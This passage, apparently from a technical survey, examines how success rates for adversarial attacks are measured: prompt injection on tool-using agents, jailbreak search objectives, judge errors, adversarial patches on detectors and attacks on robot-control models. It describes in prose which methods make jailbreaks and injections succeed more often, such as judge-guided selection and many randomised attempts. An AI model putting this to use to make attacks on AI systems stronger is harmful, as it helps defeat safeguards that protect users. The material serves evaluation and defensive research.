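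Even with that rate, subtracting one percentage from the other can mislead, because the two weight banking differently. Banking supplies 16 of the 97 user tasks but 144 of the 629 pairs, so its weight rises from 16% in the clean figure to 23% in the figure under attack. An agent that is unusually bad at banking would show a drop even if the attacks did nothing. Counting each user task in the clean figure once for every pair it appears in removes the problem.

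Attacker-goal success can also make a weak agent look safe. Debenedetti and colleagues found that less capable models were often harder to attack, and suggested that these models may try to follow the injected instructions but fail.

### Results from 2026

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran automated attacks on 80 AgentDojo pairs. The best attack succeeded in 45.2% of runs against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in 4.7% against GPT-5.

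A defence that lowers the attack success rate can also make the agent much worse at its ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a fixed set of attacks, which succeeded less than 10% of the time without any defence. A filter called PIGuard reduced that to zero, but the agent's task success without an attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

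The attack success rate also depends on the mix of user tasks. In AgentDojo's banking setting, the adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% of the time when the user had specified everything. The same attack on the same agent will therefore tend to have a higher success rate on a benchmark with more open-ended requests.

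Laboratories publish their own prompt injection results in system cards, which describe a model's tests at release. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A prompt injection rate for this model is therefore meaningful only when reported with the setting and the number of attempts.

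In later cards, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, and OpenAI wrote in September that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. These rankings show the direction of change, but a user deciding what to let an agent do needs the underlying attack success rates.

### The likelihood of an opening phrase

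A yes-or-no result gives a search no direction to follow, so many attacks on language models use a continuous search score, the likelihood that the model begins its reply with a chosen phrase of agreement. With $x$ for the input and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ for the tokens (words or parts of words) of the phrase, the average log-likelihood is

$$\ell(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(t_j \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

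A higher value means a stronger attack by this score, though papers often reverse the sign and minimise it as a loss. The score takes little compute because the model only has to evaluate a fixed phrase, not write a full reply. An attacker with access to the model's internals can also compute the score's gradient.

The weakness is that the score stops at the end of the phrase. Let $o$ stand for a reply that starts with the chosen opening. The probability of a harmful reply is

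$$P(\text{harm}) = P(o)\,P(\text{harm} \mid o) + P(\text{not } o)\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{not } o)$$

Suppose one attack raises $P(o)$ to 0.60, but only 2% of the replies that start this way are harmful, along with 1% of the others, so 1.6% of all replies are harmful. A second attack leaves $P(o)$ at 0.05, but 60% of the replies that start this way are harmful, along with 40% of the others, so 41% of all replies are harmful. A search guided by likelihood would keep the first attack and discard the second.

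Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, report a case like the first, in which an attack on Gemma 1.1 7B gave the opening phrase a probability of over 60%, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly. In another run, on Llama 3 8B, the phrase at first became more likely, then less likely once the model's most probable reply had turned harmful.

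The gap is wider for an agent with tools. Hofer and colleagues used as their target a phrase in which the agent announces the attacker's action, because an exact tool call is long and one wrong character can break it. The announcement worked better. Still, an agent can say that it will send an email and then use the wrong address, call the wrong tool or go back to the user's task.

### Searching on judged outcomes

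Geisler and colleagues replace the likelihood of one phrase with the expected harmfulness of whatever the model writes:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[H(y)\bigr]$$

Here $y$ is a reply and $H(y)$ is a judge model's score from 0 to 1. If the judge is well calibrated, this expectation equals the probability of a harmful reply, so raising the score makes the attack stronger. The experiments used both scores in two existing search methods, GCG and a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) for text, on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The table shows the percentage of requests whose replies the judge called harmful.

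| Model | GCG, likelihood | GCG, judged harm | PGD, likelihood | PGD, judged harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

In the GCG runs, the same judge guided the search and scored the result, so part of the gain could come from replies that exploit the judge's mistakes. In the PGD runs, a different judge guided the search, and the average gain was 16 points, compared with 25 in the GCG runs. This is only a partial check, because the two judges come from the same project and may make some of the same mistakes.

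On the full set of requests, the new score raised the success rate against a defended version of Llama 3 from 2% to 23%. The abstract gives 50% instead of 23%, but that figure covers only requests for which an attack had already worked on the undefended model, and the search started from those earlier replies.

Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing between candidates. When Geisler and colleagues used the likelihood score to propose changes and judged harm only to pick the best one, the attack still worked well. Random changes with the same selection rule also beat the ordinary likelihood attack by a wide margin. This matches the results for control agents, where a per-step score that takes little compute can be used to generate candidates, but the choice between them should be based on the measured return.

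*ECHO* (2026) compared four scores within one attack. Guided by likelihood, the attack reached 0.253 on StrongREJECT, a graded measure of how usable a harmful answer is. Guided by a score based on the whole response, it reached about three times that in the same running time. Counting words from the request that reappeared in the reply was barely better than choosing at random.

Evidence from tool-using agents is less clear. The 45.2% that Hofer and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B comes from a judge-guided search, while a likelihood-guided search reached 24.1%. But the searches differ in more than their score functions, since the judge-guided one has another language model write its candidates. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with the weaker GPT-5-mini to write the candidates, the judge-guided search fell to 10.7%, less than half the rate of the likelihood-guided search.

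### How judge errors change a success rate

A judge makes two kinds of error. It can count a failed attack as a success (a false positive) or miss a real success. If $s$ is the true success rate, $r$ the share of real successes the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failures it wrongly counts, then

$$\text{reported rate} = r\,s + f\,(1 - s)$$

If a judge has $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, an attack that truly succeeds half the time gets a reported rate of 50%, because the errors cancel. An attack that succeeds 2% of the time gets a reported rate of 11.6%, nearly six times the true rate. False positives therefore matter most for weak attacks and well-defended models, where there are many failures to misjudge.

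Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels. On 330 replies, none of them outright refusals, the most accurate judge was JADES, which breaks the request into smaller questions and scores each one. It wrongly counted 3.9% of the failed jailbreaks as successes. JADES also came first on a second set of 400 replies, but its own developers had introduced that set. The first result is more convincing because the 330 replies came from a rival judge's developers.

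A reported success rate can be almost correct even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. Going by Mu's figures, the JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, counted about 85 of the 330 replies as successes, while humans counted 73. About 30 of those 85 (more than a third) were wrong, and the judge missed 18 real successes. These errors partly cancelled out, so the reported rate was less than 4 percentage points too high. If another attack produced more of one error than the other, the rates for the two attacks would no longer be comparable.

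*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that this does happen. It used 6,642 human labels on replies produced by five attacks on four models. On a balanced selection, four common judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Another judge had already flagged all the labelled replies as harmful, so the sample lacks easy refusals, and the four judges would look better on ordinary output. However, flagged replies are the ones counted as successes in a success rate.

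In one of that paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction. Best-of-N tries many variants of a request and keeps the reply a judge rates worst, so each extra try adds another chance of a false positive. With a false-positive rate of 1% per reply, 100 independent tries produce at least one false success 63% of the time. The paper's correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of the successes it reports that are real. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed.

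Replies to the attack of Geisler and colleagues were also hard to judge. The judge JailJudge couldn't distinguish harmful from harmless replies at all when the attack was run on Llama 3.1 8B, and it did somewhat better on replies to the likelihood version. Human ratings also showed no clear rise in harmfulness as the attacks progressed. The labels cover only flagged replies, so the search may still have produced a larger number of harmful replies in total. Even so, these results are a reason to check a sample by hand whenever a judge has guided the search.

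Researchers can use program checks to measure a judge's errors on agents directly. Hofer and colleagues compared the judge that guided their search with AgentDojo's checks. The judge identified every successful attack, but only 52.3% of the attacks it labelled successful against Qwen3-4B, and 29.4% against GPT-5, had actually succeeded. Combined with the published accuracies, these figures imply that the judge counted about 98% of the attacks on Qwen3-4B as successes when the true share was 51%, and about 20% on GPT-5 when it was 6%. The judge rated only the intent of the agent's first response, so it counted attacks that later failed during execution. This overcounting may be acceptable in a search score, but it would make a reported success rate badly misleading.

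### Partial completions and graded severity

Some replies contain part of what the attacker asked for. Mu counts these as successes, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* does the same with any reply at level 3 or above on its scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Suppose attack A produces 40 full successes in 100 attempts, and attack B produces 5 full and 35 partial ones. If partial successes count, both attacks have a 40% success rate, but if only full successes count, B's rate falls to 5%. With half a point for each partial success, A averages 0.40 and B averages 0.225.

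A graded score is most useful when partial successes are common, or when full successes are so rare that counting them can't distinguish two attacks. It also helps when some harms are worse than others. AgentDojo's attacker goals range from sending a harmless email to giving away a security code, and its success rate weights them equally. An evaluator can assign each goal a severity before the test and report results at each severity level instead of only an average.

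For an all-or-nothing event, such as a transfer of a fixed sum, a yes-or-no count loses no information. A graded score is also only as reliable as the judge that assigns it, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no consistent relationship between individual judges' scores and human ratings of severity.

A score between 0 and 1 doesn't necessarily measure severity. Geisler and colleagues compute $H$ from how strongly the judge model favors "yes" over any other answer, so a value of 0.6 indicates an uncertain judgment, not a moderately harmful reply. StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing an answer is. In *ECHO*, the likelihood search averaged 0.253 on StrongREJECT, but this doesn't mean that 25% of attacks succeeded. By HarmBench's yes-or-no count, the search succeeded on only 8% of requests.

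### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "open the laptop", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Attackers usually search for images or objects that change these movements, and evaluators report how often the robot then fails its task.

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) attacks OpenVLA and measures action deviation, the distance from the correct action divided by the largest distance possible. A higher value means a stronger attack. Counting changed outputs would be a poor search score because OpenVLA picks one of 256 steps for each direction of movement. Neighbouring steps are almost identical, so a changed output may barely alter the arm's movement.

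The table shows three attacks on the arm's position in simulation. Without an attack, the robot failed 23.5% of its tasks.

| What the attacker optimised | Action deviation | Task failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the correct action | 11.4% | 99.5% |
| Direction and distance of the movement | 14.5% | 89.7% |
| Size of the deviation | 17.9% | 100% |

The attack with the smallest deviation caused more failures than the second one, but the results show little else because two of the three failure rates were almost at the maximum. The failure rate also depends on which movement the attack changes. When Wang, Han and colleagues forced a single movement to zero, the failure rate was over 99% for each of the three position directions but only 67.6% for one of the rotations, which many tasks don't need.

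Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, report both measures for an attack that places a small patterned ball near the robot. They tested two models, RDT and Pi0, on 13 simulated tasks. Their deviation measure is the average distance between the arm's positions with and without the ball, divided by the distance between the start and end points of the movement without the ball.

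For RDT in uncluttered scenes, the correlation across tasks between path deviation and the drop in task success is 0.99, calculated from the published results. The two measures agree much less across different versions of the attack. The full search score combines path deviation, task failure and jerky movement, and the researchers removed these terms in turn.

| Search score (RDT, uncluttered scenes) | Drop in task success, points | Path deviation |
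|---|---|---|
| All terms | 32.3 | 0.19 |
| Without jerky movement | 25.7 | 0.14 |
| Without path deviation | 22.9 | 0.12 |
| Without task failure | 18.6 | 0.18 |
| Task failure only | 14.8 | 0.08 |
| Path deviation only | 11.4 | 0.16 |
| Jerky movement only | 8.2 | 0.11 |

Removing the task-failure term hardly changed the deviation but made the drop in success more than 40% smaller. The rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.54. An arm can take a very different path to a bottle and still pick it up, while a small error at the moment of gripping ruins the attempt. Deviation is therefore a reasonable guide to which tasks a given attack will disrupt, but a poor way to choose between attacks.

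The drop in success cannot exceed the success rate before the attack, so it can understate the attack's effect when that rate is low. With RDT, the robot succeeded in only about a third of cluttered scenes before the attack and almost none during it, a drop of 31.2 points. The drop was slightly larger in uncluttered scenes, but the attack removed 54% of successes there, compared with 94% in cluttered scenes. Deviation was also higher in cluttered scenes, at 0.25.

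On a real robot, the ball lowered average success by 25.6 percentage points for RDT and 31.8 for Pi0. These drops were 81.4% and 82.2% of the drops in simulation, though the paper's text mistakenly gives those percentages as the drops themselves.

Rankings of attacks on one robot model may not hold for another. In *AttackVLA* (2025), the attack that maximises the size of the deviation succeeded in 100% of cases on OpenVLA, and the attack on direction and distance succeeded in 94.15%. On SpatialVLA, the first succeeded in 39.45% of cases and the second in 43.55%.

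As with driving agents, a success rate does not distinguish mild failures from dangerous ones, and a robot can complete its task unsafely. *SABER* (2026), which attacks robots by altering their written instructions, therefore scores three outcomes separately. On average, its attacks reduced task success by 20.6%, lengthened action sequences by 55% and increased violations of physical constraints by 33%.

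## Setting the success threshold and subtracting failures without an attack

To turn a score into a success rate, an evaluator picks a threshold, τ, and counts the attacks that push the score past it. The count is easy to read, and a few extreme cases can't dominate it as they can an average. But it ignores how far each score is from the threshold. If τ = 0.3 for a detector's confidence, an attack that leaves the confidence for a truck at 0.31 counts as a failure, the same as one that leaves it at 0.95.

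Drug trials often use a threshold to sort patients into those who responded and those who didn't, and medical statisticians have calculated how many extra patients this requires. *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* compares two groups whose scores follow normal distributions. Even with the best threshold, midway between the two averages, a trial that compares response rates needs about 60% more patients than one that compares averages. Attack scores are rarely normal, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many extra runs an evaluator needs. Using a threshold loses little useful information when most scores lie far from it, or when the harm itself has a threshold, for example when a car's software discards every box scored below 0.3.

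### The thresholds in SADA

A classifier has a natural threshold, because its label changes when the margin falls below zero. Detectors and control agents have no such point, so someone has to choose one. Hamdi and colleagues chose these values for the agents in their attack loop, where a lower score always means a stronger attack:

| Agent | Score | τ | Counts as fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | softmax margin, cut off at zero | 0 | another class ties with or beats the true one |
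| Detector | highest confidence in the true class | 0.3 | confidence of 0.3 or less |
| Driving agent | share of five trips completed | 0.6 | three or fewer trips completed |
| Racing drone | share of gates passed | 0.7 | 70% of the gates or fewer |

The threshold of 0.3 comes from an earlier attack on a detector, but no reason is given for 0.6 or 0.7. The driving threshold is lenient towards the agent, since a car that fails to arrive safely on one trip in five doesn't count as fooled. The score has only six possible values, so any τ from 0.6 up to just below 0.8 gives the same result. If τ is exactly 0.6, though, a program that adds 0.2 three times in standard floating-point arithmetic gets slightly more than 0.6 and would count the agent as not fooled. It is safer to store the number of completed trips.

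### What random settings achieve

Hamdi and colleagues also measured how often randomly chosen settings fool each agent. The table compares these rates with those of their strongest adversary.

| Task | Trained adversary | Random settings | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, average of 12 classes | 80.5% | 45.7% | 34.8 |
| Detection, bicycles | 65.8% | 13.3% | 52.5 |
| Detection, trucks | 100% | 73.8% | 26.2 |
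| Driving in a straight line | 100% | 8% | 92 |
| Driving with one turn | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| Driving between two random points | 100% | 48% | 52 |
| Drone racing, most complex tracks | 92% | 16% | 76 |

The adversary's search adds twice as much to the success rate on bicycles as on trucks. Its overall success rate is higher on trucks because random settings already hide most of them. The three driving attacks that reach 100% also improve on their random rates by very different amounts.

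The results of attacks that Hamdi and colleagues moved to new conditions are even harder to interpret without the success rate of random positions. Camera and light positions that hid a simple 3D model of a car 96.4% of the time never hid a more detailed model, although random positions hid the detailed model 26.0% of the time. In photographs of a toy motorbike, the adversary's positions succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4.3% for random ones.

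The random rate needs checking too. The 20,000 random images per class that Hamdi and colleagues rendered for training had an average fooling rate of 37.1%, while a fresh 250 per class gave the 45.7% in the table. Chance can hardly explain a gap of almost nine points over 3,000 fresh images. In the paper's detailed results, the fresh rate is 1.2 to 1.3 times the training rate in all 12 classes, so the two calculations probably differed. The search added 35 points if the fresh rate is right, or 43 if the training rate is.

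The agent's failure rate at random settings shows how hard the permitted range of conditions is for it. Subtracting that rate from the failure rate at the settings the search finds shows what the search adds. To measure how much harm a moved camera does, an evaluator would instead use a no-attack baseline, with the camera in the position the agent trained on.

### Noise in a five-run score

Five trips give a noisy estimate of how well an agent drives. If the agent completes each trip with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that it completes three or fewer and counts as fooled is

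$$P(\text{fooled}) = 1 - p^5 - 5p^4(1-p)$$

The last column of the table applies the same 60% threshold to 20 trips, which takes four times as much simulation.

| True share of trips completed | Called fooled after 5 trips | Called fooled after 20 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 26% | 3% |
| 60% | 66% | 58% |
| 40% | 91% | 98% |

An agent that completes 90% of its trips under every camera setting would therefore have a random fooling rate of 8%, the rate Hamdi and colleagues measured for driving in a straight line. Their 8% is thus no evidence that any of the random settings made the agent more likely to fail. The trained adversary's fooling rate was 100%, which is evidence that its settings did, because noise alone could not produce a rate that high.

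Assuming independence is a simplification, since the five trips have different start and end points. Suppose an agent always fails on one route and completes each of the other four 90% of the time. It completes 72% of trips on average and counts as fooled 34% of the time. An agent that completes every route 72% of the time has the same average but counts as fooled 43% of the time.

### Attack gain across viewing conditions

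An evaluator who can run the same cases with and without the attack can report the attack gain, as in the stop-sign tests. This is the failure rate with the attack minus the failure rate without it. The subtraction matters most in difficult conditions, as with the distant signs that YOLOv2 missed with or without a patch.

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) calculate the gain separately for each group of viewing conditions. They build a 3D model of a real scene from photographs, fix an adversarial patch to an object in it, and render the scene with and without the patch. They vary nine properties of the view, such as camera angle, distance and zoom, using 91 values for each property and three noise variants per value, which gives 2,457 views per scene. They do this for 59 scenes centred on one object and 28 street scenes with traffic signs.

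The gain was highest near the view the patch was designed for and fell as the camera moved away or to the side. It fell faster in the street scenes, and unevenly, because moving the camera in one direction can turn a roadside sign further from view. Yuan and Zhang use the gain for attacks that hide an object or cause any wrong label. For attacks that aim at a particular wrong label, they report the raw success rate, because a clean object would rarely get that label by accident.

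Their tests with printed patches on seven real objects were of the second kind and show how much a single average can leave out. The table compares the photographs with two predictions, one from the 3D model and one from pasting a geometrically adjusted patch onto a clean image.

| Distance and viewing angle | Success in photographs | Predicted, 3D model | Predicted, pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
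| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m, 45° or more | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| All views | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The pasted patch overestimates success by 6.5 points over all views, but it is off by almost 60 points in close views from the side. The 3D model is nearly exact on average but 17 points too high in frontal views from 3 m or more. An average attack gain can hide differences this large, so it needs a breakdown by viewing angle as well as by distance.

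### Dropping cases that fail anyway

The other remedy is to leave out every case the agent fails without an attack. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks on models that combine sound, video and text, defines the success rate as the share of originally correct answers that the attack turns wrong. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), which attacks judges that screen text for harmful content, explains that no attack can make a judge miss a case it already missed.

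Filtering changes the population. Attack gain covers every case and measures how many failures the attack adds overall. The filtered rate covers only cases the agent normally handles and measures how often the attack breaks one of them. The two can rank agents differently, as in this invented example, where the attack never turns a failure into a success:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate without attack | 10% | 60% |
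| Failure rate under attack | 40% | 80% |
| Attack gain, points | 30 | 20 |
| Filtered success rate | 33% | 50% |

The attack adds more failures to agent A, but agent B fails a larger share of the cases it can handle without an attack. Agent B's failure rate can rise by at most 40 points, because it already fails 60% of cases without an attack.

In this example, the filtered rate equals the attack gain divided by the share of cases the agent handles without an attack. Insecticide researchers use the same calculation, called Abbott's formula, to allow for mosquitoes that would have died anyway. *Insecticide resistance status of malaria vectors* applies it when 5% to 20% of the untreated mosquitoes die, and discards the test when more than 20% die. The stop-sign test of YOLOv2 had a clean miss rate of 66.4%, far above that limit.

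An attack can also turn a failure into a success, and then the formula no longer gives the filtered rate. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether detectors and small vision-language models, which locate objects from a written request, could find a pedestrian in 999 street images. The model InternVL3-2B found the person in about 276 of the plain images but in 305 when a grey square covered part of the body. Attack gain subtracts such new successes from the new failures, while the filtered rate ignores the new successes.

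Liang and colleagues prefer filtering, which counts only images in which the model still finds the person with the grey square in place. They argue that a raw success rate overstates an attack, because any patch hides part of the person, and that subtraction can understate it when the grey square alone causes many failures. The drawback of filtering is that each model gets its own set of test images. InternVL3-2B's filtered rate of 35.4% is based on its 305 remaining images, so the attack succeeded on about 108 images, or 11% of the full set.

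A filtered set can also become too small to be useful. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports a success rate for only the cases where the agent completed its task. For one combination of agent and risk type, that rate is 100%, but it is based on three cases.

Filtering has a more serious problem with agents whose results vary from run to run. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its trips with or without the attack. If an evaluator keeps the trips that the agent completed once without the attack and repeats them with it, the agent fails 20% of them by chance. The filtered success rate is then 20%, while the expected attack gain is zero. With the five-trip score and τ = 0.6, the false success rate rises to 26%. Attack gain is the safer measure for such agents, unless the evaluator repeats the clean runs often enough to know which cases the agent handles reliably.

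### What to use as the control

For a patch, "without an attack" can mean no patch or a plain patch, like the grey ones of Bayer and colleagues. Comparing with no patch shows the total damage, while comparing with a plain patch shows what the optimisation adds. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) already used a grey patch for this purpose. In *CDUPatch* (2025), plain coloured patches hid at most 10.9% of vehicles from detectors, compared with over 70% for the optimised patch, so covering part of the vehicle explains little of that result.

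Harmless-looking controls can greatly reduce task success. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) inserted an ordinary picture of a robot gripper into the camera images of a robot-control model. Task success fell to 30.4% in one setting and 4.4% in another, compared with 46.8% and 26.0% under an optimised patch. An evaluator who tested only the optimised patch might attribute the damage to the optimisation, even though an ordinary picture did more.

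For attacks on language models, the control is the same text without the injected instruction. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) runs each target model on the original documents and subtracts how often it shows the targeted behaviour anyway. For example, if an injection tells a model to use emoji, the model might have used some of them without the attack.

### Fixing τ and showing the rest

The evaluator should choose a threshold based on the harm, before seeing any attack results. For a detector, the obvious choice is the cut-off that the rest of the system uses. If that is unknown, the evaluator can choose one using clean data. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* set the cut-offs for most of its detectors where they best balanced false alarms and misses on ordinary images. For a driving agent, the threshold depends on how many failed trips its owner could accept, presumably none if the failures are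 collisions.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores can make an ineffective attack appear to work. Suppose an evaluator has 50 scores with an attack and 50 without, the attack has no effect, and no two scores are equal. If the evaluator picks the τ with the largest gain, the apparent gain will average about 12 percentage points.

Even a well-chosen threshold shows only how often attacks reach that one level, so the results should also include success rates at other thresholds. Liang and colleagues report these rates for two detectors that find objects from a written description, with a higher rate meaning a stronger attack.

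| Confidence cut-off | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDINO-Tiny, filtered success rate | 4.5% | 29.3% | 63.6% | 81.2% |
| YOLO-World, filtered success rate | 11.1% | 16.8% | 18.2% | 23.1% |

At a cut-off of 0.1, GDINO-Tiny is the more robust of the two, but at 0.3 the attack succeeds against it more than three times as often.

Raising the cut-off discards more boxes with or without an attack, so the share of missed vehicles can only rise. *CDUPatch* reports that its success rate rises as the cut-off goes from 0.3 to 0.7, and interprets this as a sign of a stronger attack. Plotting the attack gain (the success rate minus the share of vehicles missed without the patch) at each cut-off would show whether the patch's own contribution grows.

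*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) is a good model for most of this procedure. It tests agents that answer questions by querying databases, and some of its attacks try to waste computing resources. An attack succeeds if it makes a request cost more than five times as much as a normal one, a threshold that the paper justifies by the harm and then varies. For requests that trigger one very expensive query, the order of two agents depends on the threshold:

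| Cost compared with a normal request | At least 2 times | At least 5 times | At least 10 times | At least 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAnalyze | 84% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| LAMBDA | 56% | 36% | 32% | 32% |

DeepAnalyze is more vulnerable than LAMBDA to moderate waste, but less vulnerable to extreme waste. The attack success rate on LAMBDA stays at 32%, or eight of 25 requests, at thresholds of ten times normal resource use and above. These are probably the same eight requests that ran past the 30-minute time limit because LAMBDA had no way to cancel a query. An operator worried about its monthly bill would choose a low threshold, while one worried about a frozen server would choose a high one.

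A histogram of the scores, plotted beside the clean or random scores, shows where cases cluster and how many fall just above or below τ. Hamdi and colleagues include these histograms for their trained adversary and random settings. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) plots the confidences that remain after its attack on image classifiers and reports average drops of 0.62 and 0.71 for two patches of the same size. The averages alone would not show how many images kept most of their confidence.

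## Comparing attacks: common outcomes, repeated runs and reporting

A success rate with a fixed threshold and a suitable control describes one attack. To conclude that another attack is stronger, an evaluator needs a second rate that estimates the same kind of probability. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for such a comparison. First, the two probabilities must be comparable, which means that both attacks target the same event, face cases from the same population and combine repeated attempts by the same rule. Second, each published rate must be a valid measurement of its probability.

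### Best of 392 against one

Their main example of a failed comparison involves two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B. GCG appends a string of characters found by gradient search. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation reported a success rate of 89% for its method and 31% for GCG.

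Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies per request, eight at each of 49 settings, and was judged on the one that a scoring model rated worst. GCG ran 500 search steps and was judged on a single reply. Generation Exploitation's 89% therefore estimates how often the worst of 392 replies is harmful, while GCG's 31% estimates how often a single reply is. If a request has a 1% chance of a harmful answer each time, at least one of 392 independent replies will be harmful 98% of the time. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using the strings it produced during its search.

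Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 49 replies at every setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. Extra randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others a small chance where they had almost none, which made at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely for those requests.

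The control needs the same number of attempts as the attack. In a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best one succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama 2 7B with about 50 attempts per request, while the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time with one attempt each. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times with highly random sampling, 83% succeeded at least once. This reduces the jailbreak's apparent advantage from 57 percentage points to 5, although the two experiments used different judges.

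The cases must match as well. In the same comparison, political requests had the highest success rate of any category on two OpenAI models, at over 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on requests that a model is allowed to answer is little evidence of weaknesses in the model.

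### Three measures of the same attacks

Judge errors can distort comparisons between models as well as between attacks, even if the judge labels 80% of each model's replies correctly. Suppose two models each give harmful replies half the time. If the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate of harmful replies is 46%. If it flags 90% of the second model's harmful replies and 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%.

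In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored eight attacks in three ways, using 50 requests on each of three small open models. Keyword matching counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. A trained classifier rates how risky the reply is, and a Qwen3 judge rates how specific and convincing it is. The table shows success rates averaged over the three models, and a higher rate means a stronger attack.

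| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (another model revises the request) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
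| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples placed before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Unmodified request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first by two measures and last by the third, where it does worse than no attack. On one model, 31 of the 50 replies chosen for judging only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these replies as successes because they contain no refusal. The rank correlation between keyword matching and the Qwen3 judge is about −0.45. An evaluator who reported only one measure could present a weak attack as the strongest, as with the detector patches that AORR and mAP ranked in opposite orders.

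The Qwen3 judge may be wrong in other cases, since nobody checked its verdicts systematically against human labels. The attacks also had different numbers of attempts, so they can't be ranked fairly even within a single column.

### Bridges between different scores

Scores for different kinds of agent are harder still to compare. A softmax margin of 0.4 means the attack has failed. A confidence drop of 0.4 may or may not hide an object from a detector, depending on the object's starting confidence and the detector's cut-off. The meaning of a 40% loss of return depends on where the reward scale has its zero. No formula can convert one of these scores into another, because the scores don't include the starting confidence, cut-off or zero point.

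Evaluators can instead turn each score into something more general. Each way of doing so loses information.

| Common measure | What it makes comparable | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at a threshold | how often attacks cause a stated event | distance from the threshold, and how serious the event is |
| Rank order | which attack is stronger on one agent | the size of the differences |
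| Fraction of the possible loss | damage on tasks with different reward scales | the absolute loss, and whether the agent was any good |
| Budget needed for a fixed effect | how small a change is enough | what happens at other budgets |

Success rate is the best of the four measures for comparing attacks that aim at the same event. It is less informative across different events, because mislabelling 30% of photographs and making 30% of drives end in a crash are equal only in frequency.

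The ranking of attacks by strength often changes from one agent to the next. *RoAd-RL* tested three attacks on a simulated spacecraft landing, averaging the return over several perturbation budgets and dividing it by the clean return. A one-step gradient attack was the strongest of the three against a DQN agent, which kept 79% of its return, but the weakest against a SAC agent, which kept 97%. Under a ten-step version of the attack, the DQN agent kept 85% and the SAC agent 59%.

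In the same benchmark, the fraction of clean return kept under attack can be misleading when the agent is poor. A third agent, which had not learned to land well, scored between 128% and 147% of its clean return under attack. *RoAd-RL* warns against reading this as robustness and suggests that the perturbations sometimes acted as helpful noise. The clean return was probably also close to zero, as in the game Private Eye. With some defences, the same agent's ratio fell below −11.

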